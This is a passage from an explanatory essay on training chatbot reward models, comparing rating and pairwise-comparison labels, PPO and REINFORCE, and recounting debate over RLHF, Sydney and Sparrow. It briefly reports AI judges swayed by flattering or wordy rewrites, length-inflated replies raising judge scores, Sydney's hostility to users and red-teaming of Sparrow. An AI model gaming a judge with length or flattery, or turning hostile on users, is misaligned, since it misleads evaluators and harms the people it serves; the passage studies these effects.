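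| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Training on ratings and training on comparisons produced almost equal scores on RewardBench, even though RewardBench itself tests comparisons. The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Ignoring the strength of people's preferences lowered scores more than switching from ratings to comparisons did.

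The two kinds of label also complement each other. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so comparisons captured differences that the ratings missed. The model trained on ratings gave scores with a fixed meaning, typically between 0 and 4, while the best comparison-based model's scores had no fixed zero and ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ratings for filtering training data, as Google used them, and comparisons for reinforcement learning.

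This result only partly supports LaMDA's yes-or-no labels, because a five-point score carries more information. The annotators could also see both replies while scoring them, so their ratings were partly comparisons. That may be why ratings and preferences matched so much better here than in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

The researchers also used their best reward model to train a chatbot with two reinforcement learning algorithms. On Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, PPO raised the score from 55.7 to only 58.6, while a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE raised it to 85.0. REINFORCE also made replies longer, which can raise an AI judge's scores, but it still did clearly better on another benchmark that adjusts for length. With differences this large, the result of a single comparison between LaMDA's recipe and InstructGPT's could easily depend on which algorithm the researchers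 used.

### When language models do the judging

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human judges, and the format of the question can matter more for models than for people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of replies. Another model then made the rejected reply more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The judge changed its preference about 35% of the time when it compared the replies directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored each one separately.

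In another test, both replies followed all their formatting instructions and the researchers told the judge to consider nothing else, so the right answer was always a tie. Depending on the model, the judge gave the two replies identical scores 85% to 93% of the time when rating them, but called them equal only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them.

Similarly, when people judged BlenderBot, longer replies had a much bigger advantage in side-by-side comparisons than in single ratings. A reward model trained on an AI judge's comparisons could learn to favour confident or long-winded replies, and policy optimisation would then produce more of them.

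But Tripathi and colleagues tested judges in these experiments and didn't train chatbots on the judges' verdicts. A low rate of changed verdicts also isn't enough to make a judge useful for training, since a judge that gave every reply a 5 would never change its verdict. Some of the rewritten replies may also have been better than the originals, in which case changing the verdict was correct.

### Why pairwise training became standard

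If comparisons aren't clearly a better training signal, they may have become standard because they are easier to collect than ratings. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. Most people would struggle to say whether it deserves a 4 or a 5, but could probably choose between two such poems.

Easier judgements aren't necessarily more consistent, though. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, chance-corrected agreement on the raw comparisons was only moderate, at 0.49. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying votes and unclear pairs.

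Another explanation is that developers wanted reinforcement learning and adopted comparisons because OpenAI had developed the two together. Reinforcement learning doesn't require comparisons, since a classifier trained on ratings can also provide a reward, as Meta's "Love" classifier did. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. He says most machine learning researchers he had talked to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He wanted to get a basic version working so that researchers could build more ambitious methods on it, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

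Christiano didn't think RLHF was very important commercially when he wrote the essay. He thought imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that developers could fix many obvious faults in cruder ways. One commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, because RLHF seemed to be almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

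Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try, at a time when most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The commenter doubted this, arguing that good conversations are hard to produce and that RLHF gives developers finer control, especially over what a chatbot shouldn't say.

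Comparing two OpenAI models comes close to testing this disagreement. According to another commenter, OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on the model outputs people rated highest, which resembles LaMDA's fine-tuning on selected text. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used PPO with a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Someone who had tried conversing with the older model disagreed, and found ChatGPT far better on the day it came out. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, so even a large gap wouldn't have settled the question.

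The argument continued after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, Sydney, which soon became notorious for its hostility to users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the first commenter took its behaviour as evidence that supervised training wasn't good enough for a commercial product. Another participant added that ordinary benchmarks may not show how a chatbot behaves when people try to provoke it. Someone else blamed poor training, pointing out that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA were also trained without RLHF but didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did.

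Sparrow is better evidence on this point than Sydney, because DeepMind trained every version from the same base model and had people try to make each one break its rules. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on approved replies each made the chatbot break fewer rules than it did with only written instructions and examples.

Before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had used comparisons for WebGPT and InstructGPT, and Anthropic and DeepMind had built chatbots with them. ChatGPT's success therefore can't explain why developers first chose comparisons, but it may well explain why so many others followed. Companies that wanted to copy ChatGPT could use the method published in the InstructGPT paper, which relied on rankings.
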